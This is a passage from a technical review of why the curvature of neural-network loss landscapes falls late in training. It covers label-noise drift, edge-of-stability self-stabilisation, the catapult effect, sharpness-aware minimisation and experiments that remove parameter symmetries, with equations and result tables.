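| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 145.7 | 8 |

These values follow from a formula that Ziyin and colleagues derive for two-layer linear networks. As the ratio grows, the trace increases without limit. All these solutions fit the average labels equally well, so the extra curvature comes from the noise alone.

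They tested the formula on a regression task with two outputs. Networks with more unbalanced noise converged to sharper solutions, and the theory predicted roughly where the sharpness would reach 2/η. In a run that flattened, sharpness fell together with the gradient fluctuations and showed no relation to the training loss. In a run that sharpened, the fluctuations kept shrinking as sharpness first fell and then rose, but toward the end both rose together. The leading-order penalty can't explain this last stage, which they attribute to higher-order effects of the learning rate.

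*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* extends the result to linear networks of any depth. In the limit of small learning rates, every global minimum of the entropic loss has the same Hessian eigenvalues, whatever the initial weights. The Hessian trace at these minima is the lowest possible only if the label noise is equally strong in all output directions. Otherwise, for a given task and number of layers, the trace grows at least like the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variances, and at most like the ratio itself. The largest eigenvalue has the same bounds when the inputs, the task and the noise share suitable axes.

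Switching a sharpening linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which supports noise as the cause. In fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, unbalanced label noise led to a higher Hessian trace than balanced noise, with both the squared loss and cross-entropy. The trace levelled off at extreme noise ratios, probably because the drift becomes too slow to finish within the run.

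Both papers suggest that unbalanced noise could help explain sharpening in language models, since a word like "the" is often easy to predict and a noun or verb is much harder. Measurements in large language models fit this only partly, because in Apertus and SmolLM3 the steep rise came only once the learning rate began to fall, when a drift caused by noise should slow down.

The exactly solvable model gives the end point but not the path or the time needed to reach it. It also keeps only the leading effect of the learning rate, so it doesn't cover the edge of stability. Its authors acknowledge these limits and suggest that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening. The theory in *Neural Thermodynamics* also requires exact symmetries, while many flat directions in real networks are only approximate.

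### How slow the drift is

The parameters settle across the valley in about 1/η steps but take about 1/η² steps to move far along it. In the two-weight model, the imbalance halves in about 0.69/(η²r²) steps.

| Learning rate η | Squared residual r² | Steps to halve the imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 6,900 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 693,000 |

With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, 693,000 steps would take about 1,770 epochs. Larger batches slow the drift further because they average out the noise. Momentum speeds it up, and according to Damian and colleagues, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 makes the curvature penalty ten times stronger. When the learning rate η is small, the drift is still far faster than jumping to a separate basin, which Li and colleagues expect to take a number of steps exponential in 1/η.

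Cutting the learning rate tenfold slows the drift a hundredfold per step, so little drift occurs once the rate decays at the end of a typical schedule. The loss matters as much as the learning rate, because in a network that can fit all its training labels, each example's gradient shrinks with its residual, which reduces the batch noise. Under cross-entropy, the gradients shrink as the predictions become confident. The drift is therefore weakest after the network classifies every training example correctly, which is when the clearest late falls in sharpness occur.

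Noise can cause a large late fall in curvature only if its source stays active after the training loss levels off. Random label errors meet this condition by design. Blanc and colleagues note that training with them is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ. No network can fit both copies, so the gradients never vanish. Blanc and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that other hard-to-fit data could have the same effect. Whether the resulting drift flattens or sharpens the minimum would then depend on how evenly the remaining errors are spread across the outputs.

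## How instability at large learning rates leads to flatter regions

The drift caused by gradient noise weakens as a network fits its data. Too large a learning rate η can also push training toward flatter regions, even with full batches, which have no gradient noise. The push comes from wide swings in the parameters that begin once sharpness exceeds 2/η.

The valley L(x, z) = ½(1 + z²)x² is enough to show the process. One step of gradient descent gives

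x′ = (1 − η(1 + z²)) x and z′ = (1 − ηx²) z.

With η = 0.25, the valley floor is stable where the curvature across the valley, 1 + z², is below 8. Suppose a run starts just off the floor at z = 3, where this curvature is 10.

| Step | x | z | Curvature across the valley, 1 + z² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.96 | 9.8 | 0.30 |
| 11 | −0.61 | 2.65 | 8.0 | 1.50 |
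| 12 | 0.62 | 2.40 | 6.8 | 1.28 |
| 14 | 0.18 | 2.08 | 5.3 | 0.09 |
| End | 0 | 2.06 | 5.2 | 0 |

At first, x changes sign at each step and its magnitude grows by about half, while z hardly moves. Once x is large, z shrinks quickly, the curvature drops below 8 and the oscillations in x die out. Sharpness then stays at 5.2 because the loss is constant along the valley floor. In a real network, progressive sharpening usually raises it again.

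### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derive this feedback for general loss functions. Let S be the sharpness, u the sharpest direction and x the displacement along it. Including the cubic term of the loss, the gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ).

The middle term makes the parameters swing back and forth. The last term appears because the third derivative of the loss, taken twice along u, equals the gradient of the sharpness. This term depends on x², so swings to either side have the same effect, and every step also moves the parameters toward lower sharpness. In the valley example, the term is zx², the same slope that produces the drift under gradient noise.

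Now let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Let α = −∇L · ∇S, which measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Then, approximately,

x′ = −(1 + ηy) x and y′ = y + η(α − ½βx²).

While x is small, sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once sharpness passes 2/η, x grows exponentially. When x² exceeds 2α/β, sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, x shrinks and the cycle starts again. In continuous time, these dynamics follow the predator–prey equations from ecology, whose cycles neither grow nor shrink.

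Sharpness therefore stays near 2/η on average, and training roughly follows gradient descent restricted to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. This explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it would fall late in a run with a constant learning rate.

The theory assumes that only one eigenvalue crosses the limit and that α is positive along the restricted path. For networks with one weight per layer, the restricted region that the theory uses can also split into separate pieces, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, point out. They prove that sharpness rises past the limit and falls back in a linear network with three weights and the loss

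½λ₁(ab₁)² + ½λ₂(ab₂ − 1)².

Here b₁ multiplies a large but irrelevant input feature, and b₂ multiplies a small feature that determines the answer. Fitting the second feature raises a, which also raises the sharpness, since the sharpness is close to λ₁a². Once the sharpness exceeds the limit, b₁ starts to oscillate and pushes a back down, while b₂ keeps growing. Training therefore moves toward the flatter part of the curve ab₂ = 1. With λ₁ = 100 and η = 1/20, a minimum on this curve is stable only if a is at most about 0.63, so b₂ must be at least about 1.58. The proof requires a cap on the size of b₁.

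### The catapult effect

A more abrupt version occurs when the learning rate is too large from the start. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analyse a linear network with n hidden neurons, one training example and a target of 0. If f is the output and λ the nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, gradient descent obeys

f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f and λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

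These equations are exact. When ηλ is between 2 and 4, f initially grows and λ falls, slowly at first because its change is divided by n. With n = 1,000, η = 1, λ = 3 and f = 1, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 336 in six steps, while λ falls to 1.8. One step later λ is 0.32, and it settles near 0.24, far below the stability limit of 2.

In this model, training diverges if η exceeds 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial value of λ. In an infinitely wide network, λ never changes and training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ₀. Deep networks showed the same three regimes in Lewkowycz and colleagues' experiments, but with ReLU the upper limit was about 12/λ₀.

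The number of steps the catapult takes grows only like log n, so it normally happens within the first 100 or so steps of training. It is still relevant to late training because, when only one eigenvalue is unstable, the cycles at the edge of stability resemble a series of small catapults.

### Averaging out the oscillations

Often several eigenvalues reach 2/η together, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model the average path instead of each swing. With one unstable direction, x averages zero but x² has a positive average, σ². The average path, called the central flow, obeys

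dθ/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The sharpness stays exactly at 2/η only when σ² is 2α/β, the balance point in the self-stabilisation equations. The central flow amounts to gradient flow without the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. Its loss always falls, but never faster than under gradient flow from the same point.

If ordinary descent would lower the sharpness, σ² becomes zero and training leaves the edge of stability. This should happen late in a cross-entropy run, when the network's growing confidence in its predictions reduces the curvature.

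In tests on several architectures with the squared loss, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent and predicted the size of the oscillations, while gradient flow moved away from it. Cohen and colleagues also tested a flow that penalises squared gradients, the same correction that underlies the entropic loss. This flow improved slightly on gradient flow during stable training but failed at the edge of stability. The central flow's derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, and the flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates. Large spikes and accumulated errors also seem more common with cross-entropy.

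### Flattening hidden by the stability limit

At the edge of stability, sharpness stays near 2/η even if the surrounding landscape is becoming flatter. One way to detect the change is to compute the sharpness that training would reach if it continued from the current point with infinitely small steps. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, prove that this value falls steadily during gradient descent in networks with one weight per layer trained with squared loss, and they observe the same in practical networks.

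In the two-weight model, this value falls as the imbalance between the weights shrinks, and the imbalance shrinks only when the residual r is nonzero. In a stable run r soon approaches zero, but oscillations can keep it large. With η = 0.2 and r near 1, the imbalance shrinks by 4% per step. The 2025 paper *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* proves a similar reduction for shallow linear networks, including at learning rates below the stability limit.

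In *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) call the cumulative effect of repeated instabilities "progressive flattening". They tested for it by training at a large learning rate, cutting the rate at different times and comparing the resulting sharpness. Cutting the rate raises the limit on sharpness, so sharpness can then rise to a level that depends on the landscape around the parameters.

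One set of runs used a network with four hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The runs cut the learning rate to 0.01 at different epochs. The highest sharpness reached after the cut was lower when the initial rate was larger or the cut came later.

A repeat of the test used VGG10, a small convolutional network with 47,892 parameters, and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate started at 0.086 or higher and was later cut to 0.021, which raised the stability limit from at most 23 to about 95. Training continued until training accuracy exceeded 99.99%. Again, the networks that had spent longer at a large rate ended with lower sharpness. Most also had higher validation accuracy, although each extra period at the large rate helped less.

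Within each experiment, all the runs had the same limit after the cut, so the limit can't explain the differences between them. The large-rate phase must have had a lasting effect, but that effect may not have been movement toward a flatter part of a valley. The VGG10 runs used cross-entropy, so their curvature could have differed because the networks differed in confidence, even at the same accuracy. They also used batch normalisation without weight decay, so faster weight growth at larger steps could have lowered the curvature too. The Fashion-MNIST network had no normalisation layers, so its results are less open to the weight-growth explanation.

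*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that lower sharpness often comes with larger weights. It compares networks trained from the same initial weights at different learning rates. Below a critical learning rate, the final sharpness and the sum of the absolute weights hardly change with the learning rate. Above it, the final sharpness follows 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and the sum of the absolute weights increases with η. The critical rate is 2 divided by the highest sharpness on the gradient-flow path, so a peak of 200 gives a critical rate of 0.01.

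This transition appeared in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and in vision transformers. It also appeared with the squared loss, where growing confidence can't flatten the landscape. But the comparison is between finished runs, so it doesn't show that sharpness fell late in any of them.

### Rotating eigenvectors

Wang and Roberts propose that instability leads to flatter regions because it rotates the sharpest eigenvectors. Their simplest model is a product of two weights, with loss θ₁²θ₂². If θ₂ is much larger than θ₁, changing θ₁ has the larger effect on the loss, and the sharpest eigenvector points almost entirely along θ₁. They measure this alignment by R, the eigenvector's component along θ₁ divided by its component along θ₂, ignoring signs. For this loss,

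R = q + √(q² + 1), where q = (θ₂² − θ₁²) / (4|θ₁θ₂|).

At θ₁ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 10, R is about 50 and the stability limit on the learning rate is 0.01. One step with η = 0.0095 raises R to about 56, but one with η = 0.013 lowers it to about 31. Stable steps align the eigenvector more closely with θ₁, while unstable steps rotate it away from θ₁.

The sharpest eigenvectors in the Fashion-MNIST network similarly rotated gradually as an instability grew, and cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value immediately reversed the rotation. In another test, blocking updates along the unstable directions made sharpness rise slowly and smoothly, as it does at a small learning rate. This confirms that movement along those directions drives the instability.

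The link from rotation to flatter regions is weaker. Wang and Roberts call it a conjecture and note that rotation alone doesn't guarantee recovery, since training still diverges if the learning rate is extremely large. In the two-weight product, sharpness falls because the oscillations in θ₁ shrink θ₂, as in the valley example. Recovery in the real network was much more abrupt than the model predicts.

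An earlier study, *SANE* (Wang and Roberts, 2023), also gives reason for caution. During one instability at a learning rate of 0.05, the top Hessian eigenvector turned most just after the loss peaked. But the eigenvector was similar before and after the spikes at this learning rate, so moderate instabilities apparently changed the Hessian only slightly.

In the 2024 experiments, α was mostly negative, which Wang and Roberts present as evidence against the self-stabilisation theory's assumption that α is positive. But the theory requires this only on the restricted path, not at every point of the oscillating run. When x is large, the measured gradient already includes the term that lowers sharpness, which can make α negative even if sharpness is still rising along the average path.

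### The gap below the limit with minibatches

Batch noise adds to the swings along the sharpest direction. Liao and colleagues include it in the self-stabilisation equations as noise with variance s² along that direction. Sharpness is steady on average when the mean of x² is 2α/β, as before. But for the swings themselves to stay the same size, we need

⟨x²⟩ = (1 + ηy)²⟨x²⟩ + η²s².

Since the noise keeps adding to x², the first term has to shrink it, which requires a negative y. For a small gap, the average sharpness is therefore

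2/η − ηβs²/(4α).

They tested the prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 200. In a fully connected tanh network, sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. For the tanh network, the gap between SGD and full-batch training shrank roughly as B^−1.27 as the batch size B increased, compared with a predicted B^−1. The formula's absolute predictions are less certain because they depend heavily on the estimate of α.

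The formula also suggests how sharpness could fall late in training at a constant learning rate. If progressive sharpening weakens while the noise persists, α shrinks and the gap widens. Liao and colleagues treat α as constant and do not test this. In a network that can fit all its labels, the noise would shrink too, so whether the gap widens would depend on whether progressive sharpening or the noise declines faster.

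*Edge of Stochastic Stability* shows that with minibatches, batch sharpness settles at 2/η instead. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that the loss can keep oscillating for reasons other than instability, so a jagged loss curve doesn't show that a run has reached the stability limit.

### What the valley contributes

Instability at a large step size can move the weights to a flatter region only if the loss landscape has one. A quadratic loss doesn't, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Adding the same constant to every logit before the softmax doesn't change the curvature either. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by the same constant does change it. A conservation law prevents gradient flow from moving the weights along this rescaling direction, but large oscillations break that law.

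Damian and colleagues' simplest derivation assumes that the gradient of the sharpness, ∇S, points in a flat direction of the loss. If the loss curved upward along ∇S, the parameters would tend to return after each instability. Their full theorem doesn't need this assumption. The flat region also doesn't have to be a valley of minima, because self-stabilisation works even while the loss is still high.

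For training to settle at a minimum, the valley must also contain points whose sharpness is below the stability limit. The lowest sharpness in the two-weight model is 2, so no minimum is stable if η exceeds 1. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) analyses learning rates close to this kind of boundary in deep linear networks. At the minima it considers, all L layers contribute equally to the network's largest singular value σ, and the sharpness is Lσ^(2 − 2/L). With two layers and σ = 1, the sharpness is 2, as in the two-weight model.

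Unlike the drift caused by persistent label noise, the push from instability stops once sharpness is safely below 2/η, so the run in the valley example ended at z = 2.06 instead of continuing to the flattest point at z = 0. Sharpness almost halved during the run, but the valley has exactly one flat direction at every point, so the minimum the run reached was no more degenerate than the one it started near.

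## Tests of whether degeneracy explains the decline

To explain a late fall in curvature by degeneracy, researchers have to identify something that changed while the curvature was falling and show that this change lowers the particular measure that fell. They also have to rule out growing confidence and growing weights as the cause. The best evidence would come from removing the degeneracy, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the decline disappears.

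### The argument from constancy

An architecture's exact symmetries don't change during training, so their number can't explain a trend. For a ReLU network with S parameters and an H-dimensional rescaling orbit, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that the Hessian has at most S − H nonzero eigenvalues at a smooth stationary point. This limit doesn't depend on how sharp the minimum is or how long training took to reach it.

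The eigenvalues along the orbits can still shrink with the gradient. Degeneracy can explain flattening beyond this only if new degeneracies form during training or something moves the parameters along existing flat directions to a place where the curvature across those directions is lower.

Weight decay can cause such movement, but it doesn't aim for the flattest point. Within a rescaling orbit it favours equal norms for the weights on either side. Take two linear layers with 784 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and ten outputs, trained with the squared loss. The Hessian trace is

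784‖W₂‖² + 10‖W₁‖²,

which is lowest on the orbit when ‖W₁‖² is 78.4 times ‖W₂‖². At the balanced point that weight decay favours, the trace is about 4.5 times higher. So weight decay could move this network along its orbit and make it sharper by this measure.

### Moving toward more symmetric settings

The best reply to the argument from constancy is that training may approach more symmetric points. The architecture's symmetries are fixed, but more of them leave the current weights unchanged once neurons become identical. If three neurons are identical, for example, all six ways of ordering them give the same weights. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proposes that learning consists mainly of jumps to more or less symmetric weights.

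The best support for this reply is that Chen and colleagues counted fewer independent neurons late in training. This does not establish that the fall in independent neurons lowers the curvature, because merging neurons can leave the sharpness unchanged, and pairs of neurons that diverge along a channel raise it.

If the approach to symmetric settings causes late flattening, networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, should show less of it. Chen and colleagues note that neurons with these connections have to meet stricter conditions before SGD becomes trapped. Arjevani's *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* finds that the connections can remove some of the flat directions associated with nearby symmetric settings, leaving a structure that the weight symmetries explain. The existing data are only suggestive. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions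 of DNN Loss* reported a decline in both ResNet-32 and a plain convolutional network, but the paper tracked the largest eigenvalues, not the bulk, and the two networks differ in many other ways.

### Networks without the symmetries

A more direct approach is to build networks that lack the symmetries. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. First, they froze some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, with a different set frozen for each neuron, so that no two neurons are interchangeable. The frozen weights have to be large to have much effect, with a standard deviation of 1, for example, when the trained weights are around 0.03. Second, in a separate design, they changed the activation function so that a fixed random mixture of all the neurons in a layer controls how much of each neuron's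 signal passes through.

They proved that the new activation function lacks the properties that produce permutation and rescaling symmetries. For the frozen weights, they proved only that permutation symmetries disappear when the frozen values are zero, though they expect the rescaling symmetry to disappear too.

Freezing weights had the larger effect on the landscape. The table compares ordinary networks with frozen-weight ones on CIFAR-10. The loss barrier is the loss halfway between two independently trained networks, minus the average of their losses.

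| Property | Ordinary ResNets | ResNets with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss barrier, networks eight times the usual width | 2.64 | 0.03 |
| Runs in which the loss never rises on the straight line from start to finish | 26.3% | 100% |
| Points on that line where the loss curves upward or is straight | 55% | 77% |
| Average distance per parameter between two trained networks | 0.0034 | 0.0051 |
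| Epochs needed to reach 70% training accuracy | 11 | Up to 72 |

Removing symmetries made the landscape look much more like a single bowl, although the trained networks were no closer together. On a graph-learning task, the frozen-weight networks overfitted less than ordinary networks. They reached 70.7% accuracy in training and 70.1% in validation, compared with 84.6% and 71.6% for ordinary networks.

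But Lim and colleagues did not track sharpness or any other Hessian measure during training. Their closest result is the share of points where the loss curves upward, which depends only on the sign of the curvature along one line. Networks with frozen weights also train more slowly and may still have a higher loss after the same number of steps, so late curvature should be compared at equal loss. Permutations also create no flat directions, so removing them tests the approach to symmetric settings more than movement along a valley.

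**Removing the trap.** Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, went after the collapse itself. They trained on

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ₀ is a small random vector that stays fixed and γ is the strength of the weight decay. The shift by θ₀ alone removes no symmetry, because it just moves the symmetric points somewhere else. Weight decay, however, pulls toward θ = 0, which is no longer one of them. A network at a symmetric point now feels a gradient proportional to γ and to the size of θ₀, and this gradient pushes it away.

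The method prevented collapse in several settings. When a network trained on handwritten digits started with many identical neurons, ordinary training stayed stuck at a high loss under both SGD and Adam. With the shift, the starting point no longer affected the final solution. In a ResNet-18 that learned features from CIFAR-100 without labels, 70% of the eigenvalues measuring the variation in its final features were practically zero without the shift, and none were with it. The shift also raised the accuracy of a simple classifier using those features from 22.2% to about 32%. In ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, a small enough shift made no significant difference to a ResNet-18's accuracy.

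Ziyin and colleagues also tested the frozen-weight method on a regression problem with a rescaling symmetry. The weights still collapsed to zero in pairs, as they did under ordinary SGD, so freezing weights does not reliably remove every symmetric trap.

These experiments are good evidence that symmetric points cause collapse. They don't test whether collapse causes a fall in curvature, since Ziyin and colleagues report the ranks of feature and gradient matrices, which don't depend on the size of the nonzero eigenvalues. The shifted data loss ℓ(θ + θ₀) keeps all its orbits and their flat directions, so even if someone measured curvature with this method, an unchanged decline would be evidence against collapse as the cause but not against a drift along the valley.

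Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, removed a continuous symmetry from transformer language models with 124 million parameters. The internal coordinates of attention heads can normally be rotated without changing the output. They broke this symmetry by adding random, untrained biases to the queries and values, with new biases for each batch. Simple optimisers then came closer to the performance of more complex ones that use more memory, and sometimes matched it. The symmetry clearly matters for training, but the reported outcomes, validation loss and performance on reasoning tasks, do not test whether it explains the flattening. These rotations could not have flattened the landscape anyway, because they preserve the Hessian's eigenvalues.

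Breaking a symmetry in the parameters may not break it on the data. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers whose inputs vary in only a few directions, as real data and learned features often do. Suppose a neuron's weight for its first input is frozen at zero, but its second input is always a tenth of the first. The neuron can still respond to the first input through the second, using a weight ten times as large as the first input would have needed. It can therefore compute the same function as an unfrozen neuron on all the data, and differs only in the size of the weights it needs. Weight decay then favours one arrangement of neurons over another, strongly or weakly depending on the data.

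Bürgin and colleagues conclude that large families of nearly equivalent solutions can persist in networks without exact symmetries. This limits what a removal experiment can establish, because if curvature still fell late in a frozen-weight network, movement among such nearly equivalent solutions could be responsible. Some flat directions have nothing to do with symmetry between neurons. For example, the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every training image don't affect the training loss, and freezing other weights doesn't change that.

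### Flatness after factoring out symmetries

One can also correct the measurement instead of changing the network. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) put each trained ReLU network into a standard form before measuring its flatness. They rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights had length 1, and multiplied its outgoing weights by the original length. They also fixed the length of the last layer's weights, which changes the class scores but not the predicted class. To compare two networks, they reordered the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible.

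In the two-weight model, the minima (4, ¼) and (1, 1) both become (1, 1), so the sharpness of the first falls from 16.06 to 2, matching the second. For the same reason, this kind of measurement would not show the spike that Zhang and colleagues produced by rescaling a ReLU layer.

Pittorino and colleagues measured flatness on the training error, the share of misclassified examples, instead of the loss. Scaling up the last layer makes a network more confident without changing any predicted class, so it can't make the network look flatter on this measure. They compared networks trained with ordinary SGD, with a method designed to find flat solutions, and from a starting point chosen to produce poor generalisation. After factoring out the symmetries, they found that flatter solutions still generalised better. Flatter solutions were also closer together, with lower barriers between them, but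 this pattern was stable only after the correction. The correction is approximate because it ignores biases and batch-normalisation parameters when describing the landscape.

Differences in flatness between solutions are therefore not just an artefact of rescaling. But Pittorino and colleagues compared only finished networks, so it isn't known how much of a late decline during training would remain after accounting for rescaling.

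The correction would also remove any flattening caused by drift along a rescaling orbit, which is one of the proposed explanations. In the two-weight model, label noise causes this drift, so the corrected flatness stays constant once training reaches the valley. If the decline disappears after correction, it could therefore come from this drift, growing confidence or some other change of scale. Any decline that remains must involve a change in the function or a degeneracy other than rescaling.

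### Walking along the flat directions

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) deliberately explored the flat directions around trained networks. Their loss measured how far a network's outputs had moved from the original network's, so it started at zero. In each iteration, they took a small step along directions in which the Hessian of this loss was nearly zero, then a few gradient steps to restore the outputs. They recomputed the flat directions as the network moved.

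The first tests used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each had 64 hidden neurons and 4,611 parameters, and had to remember the last signal received on each of three channels. Networks this small make it possible to compute every Hessian eigenvalue. A few directions carried almost all the curvature, but the other eigenvalues decayed smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between steep and flat directions. The number of flat directions therefore depends on the eigenvalue threshold chosen.

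| Largest eigenvalue that counts as flat, relative to the sharpness | Flat directions (median of five networks) | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,896 | 62.8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% |

The choice of threshold matters for any claim that flat directions multiply during training. Suppose the largest eigenvalue grew tenfold and all the others stayed the same. With a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶ times the largest eigenvalue, the count of flat directions would jump from 2,896 to 3,684, even though the network had only become sharper. With a fixed threshold, the count would stay the same. If instead every eigenvalue fell tenfold, the count would jump with the fixed threshold but not with the relative one.

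Near-zero curvature also did not guarantee a constant loss. In the four networks that Huang and colleagues checked, the original task loss still had a small gradient after training, and several hundred of its Hessian eigenvalues were negative. Over 300 steps along the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest, the loss increased about tenfold, almost entirely because of the gradient. When they kept the outputs fixed instead, the task loss stayed within 10% of its original value.

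The main walks took 600 to 2,000 steps and kept the task loss below 0.01. Even walks in a random flat direction changed the networks' internal workings about as much as retraining them from a new starting point. The original networks stored their eight possible memories as eight fixed points, internal states that don't change when there is no input. After one such walk, the fixed points were gone and the internal state kept drifting inside eight separate regions, but the output still held the right memory.

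In an image classifier with 22 million parameters, a walk steered toward different internal representations changed the weights by only 1.3%. The final representations were less similar to the original ones than an untrained network's are. The classifier's top prediction stayed the same for nearly all the images used to guide the walk, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%.

Two further experiments bear on whether training drifts toward degenerate solutions on its own. In one, Huang and colleagues steered a trained recurrent network to have as many removable neurons as possible. They could then delete 53 of its 64 neurons, and the remaining 11 still performed the task perfectly. A low-loss path therefore connected the trained network to a far more degenerate solution, but ordinary training had not reached that solution.

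The other experiment resumed ordinary SGD for 8,000 steps from the ends of steered walks. The loss fell, but the weights moved only a short distance and the networks kept the unusual properties that the walks had given them. One would expect this if drift along a valley becomes very slow once the errors are small. The result doesn't rule out drift over much longer runs or under stronger noise.

In convolutional networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-100, the share of flat directions grew with width and shrank as the number of classes increased. All these measurements use fully trained networks, so they show which directions are flat at the end of training but not how curvature changed during training.

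### A few epochs of sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser designed to find flat regions. At each step it moves uphill by a short distance ρ, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with SGD and switched to SAM at different epochs, keeping the starting weights, batch order and total number of epochs the same.

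Sharpness dropped greatly even when sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was used only for the last few epochs, and ended close to the level of a run that had used SAM throughout. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, one to five epochs of SAM brought the test error close to that of full SAM training.

Zhou and colleagues then checked the straight line between the solution from SGD alone and the one from a run that finished with SAM. They found no loss barrier along it, and the estimated curvature rose gradually toward the SGD solution, so by this test both solutions lie in the same valley.

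Their theory explains the speed through instability. In a simplified version of SAM, the uphill move is ρ times the gradient instead of having a fixed length. Near a minimum, one full-batch step then multiplies the displacement along a direction with curvature h by

1 − ηh(1 + ρh).

Gradient descent has the same factor without the ρh. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 20, but this version of SAM only up to about 12.4. Gradient descent can therefore stay at a minimum with a sharpness of 15, while SAM leaves it exponentially fast and settles at a flatter point in the same valley. This resembles the push at the edge of stability, except that switching optimiser lowers the limit while the learning rate stays the same.

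Their small example has the loss ½ tanh²(v tanh u). Every point on the line v = 0 is a minimum, with sharpness tanh²u, so moving from u = 2 to u = 0.5 would lower the sharpness from 0.93 to 0.21. SGD converged to a relatively sharp point on this line. After the switch to SAM, the parameters jumped off the line and returned to it at a smaller u.

The switch changes the update rule but not the architecture, so the network's exact symmetries stay the same, yet sharpness falls within a few epochs. This supports the second half of the argument from constancy, that flat directions make flattening possible but something else has to drive it. It also means that ordinary SGD had left much of the available flattening undone, even near the end of a 200-epoch run. Any late decline in sharpness under SGD in these networks had stopped, or was moving too slowly, well short of the flattest part of the valley.

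Zhou and colleagues measured the ordinary largest Hessian eigenvalue, so changes in weight scale or confidence may account for some of the drop. They can't explain the whole difference between the two solutions, because the lower test error means the predictions changed too.

The reverse switch, using SAM early in training and SGD afterwards, left networks about as sharp as using SGD throughout. This suggests that SGD does not only drift toward flatter points, since it would then have kept the flatness that SAM had gained.
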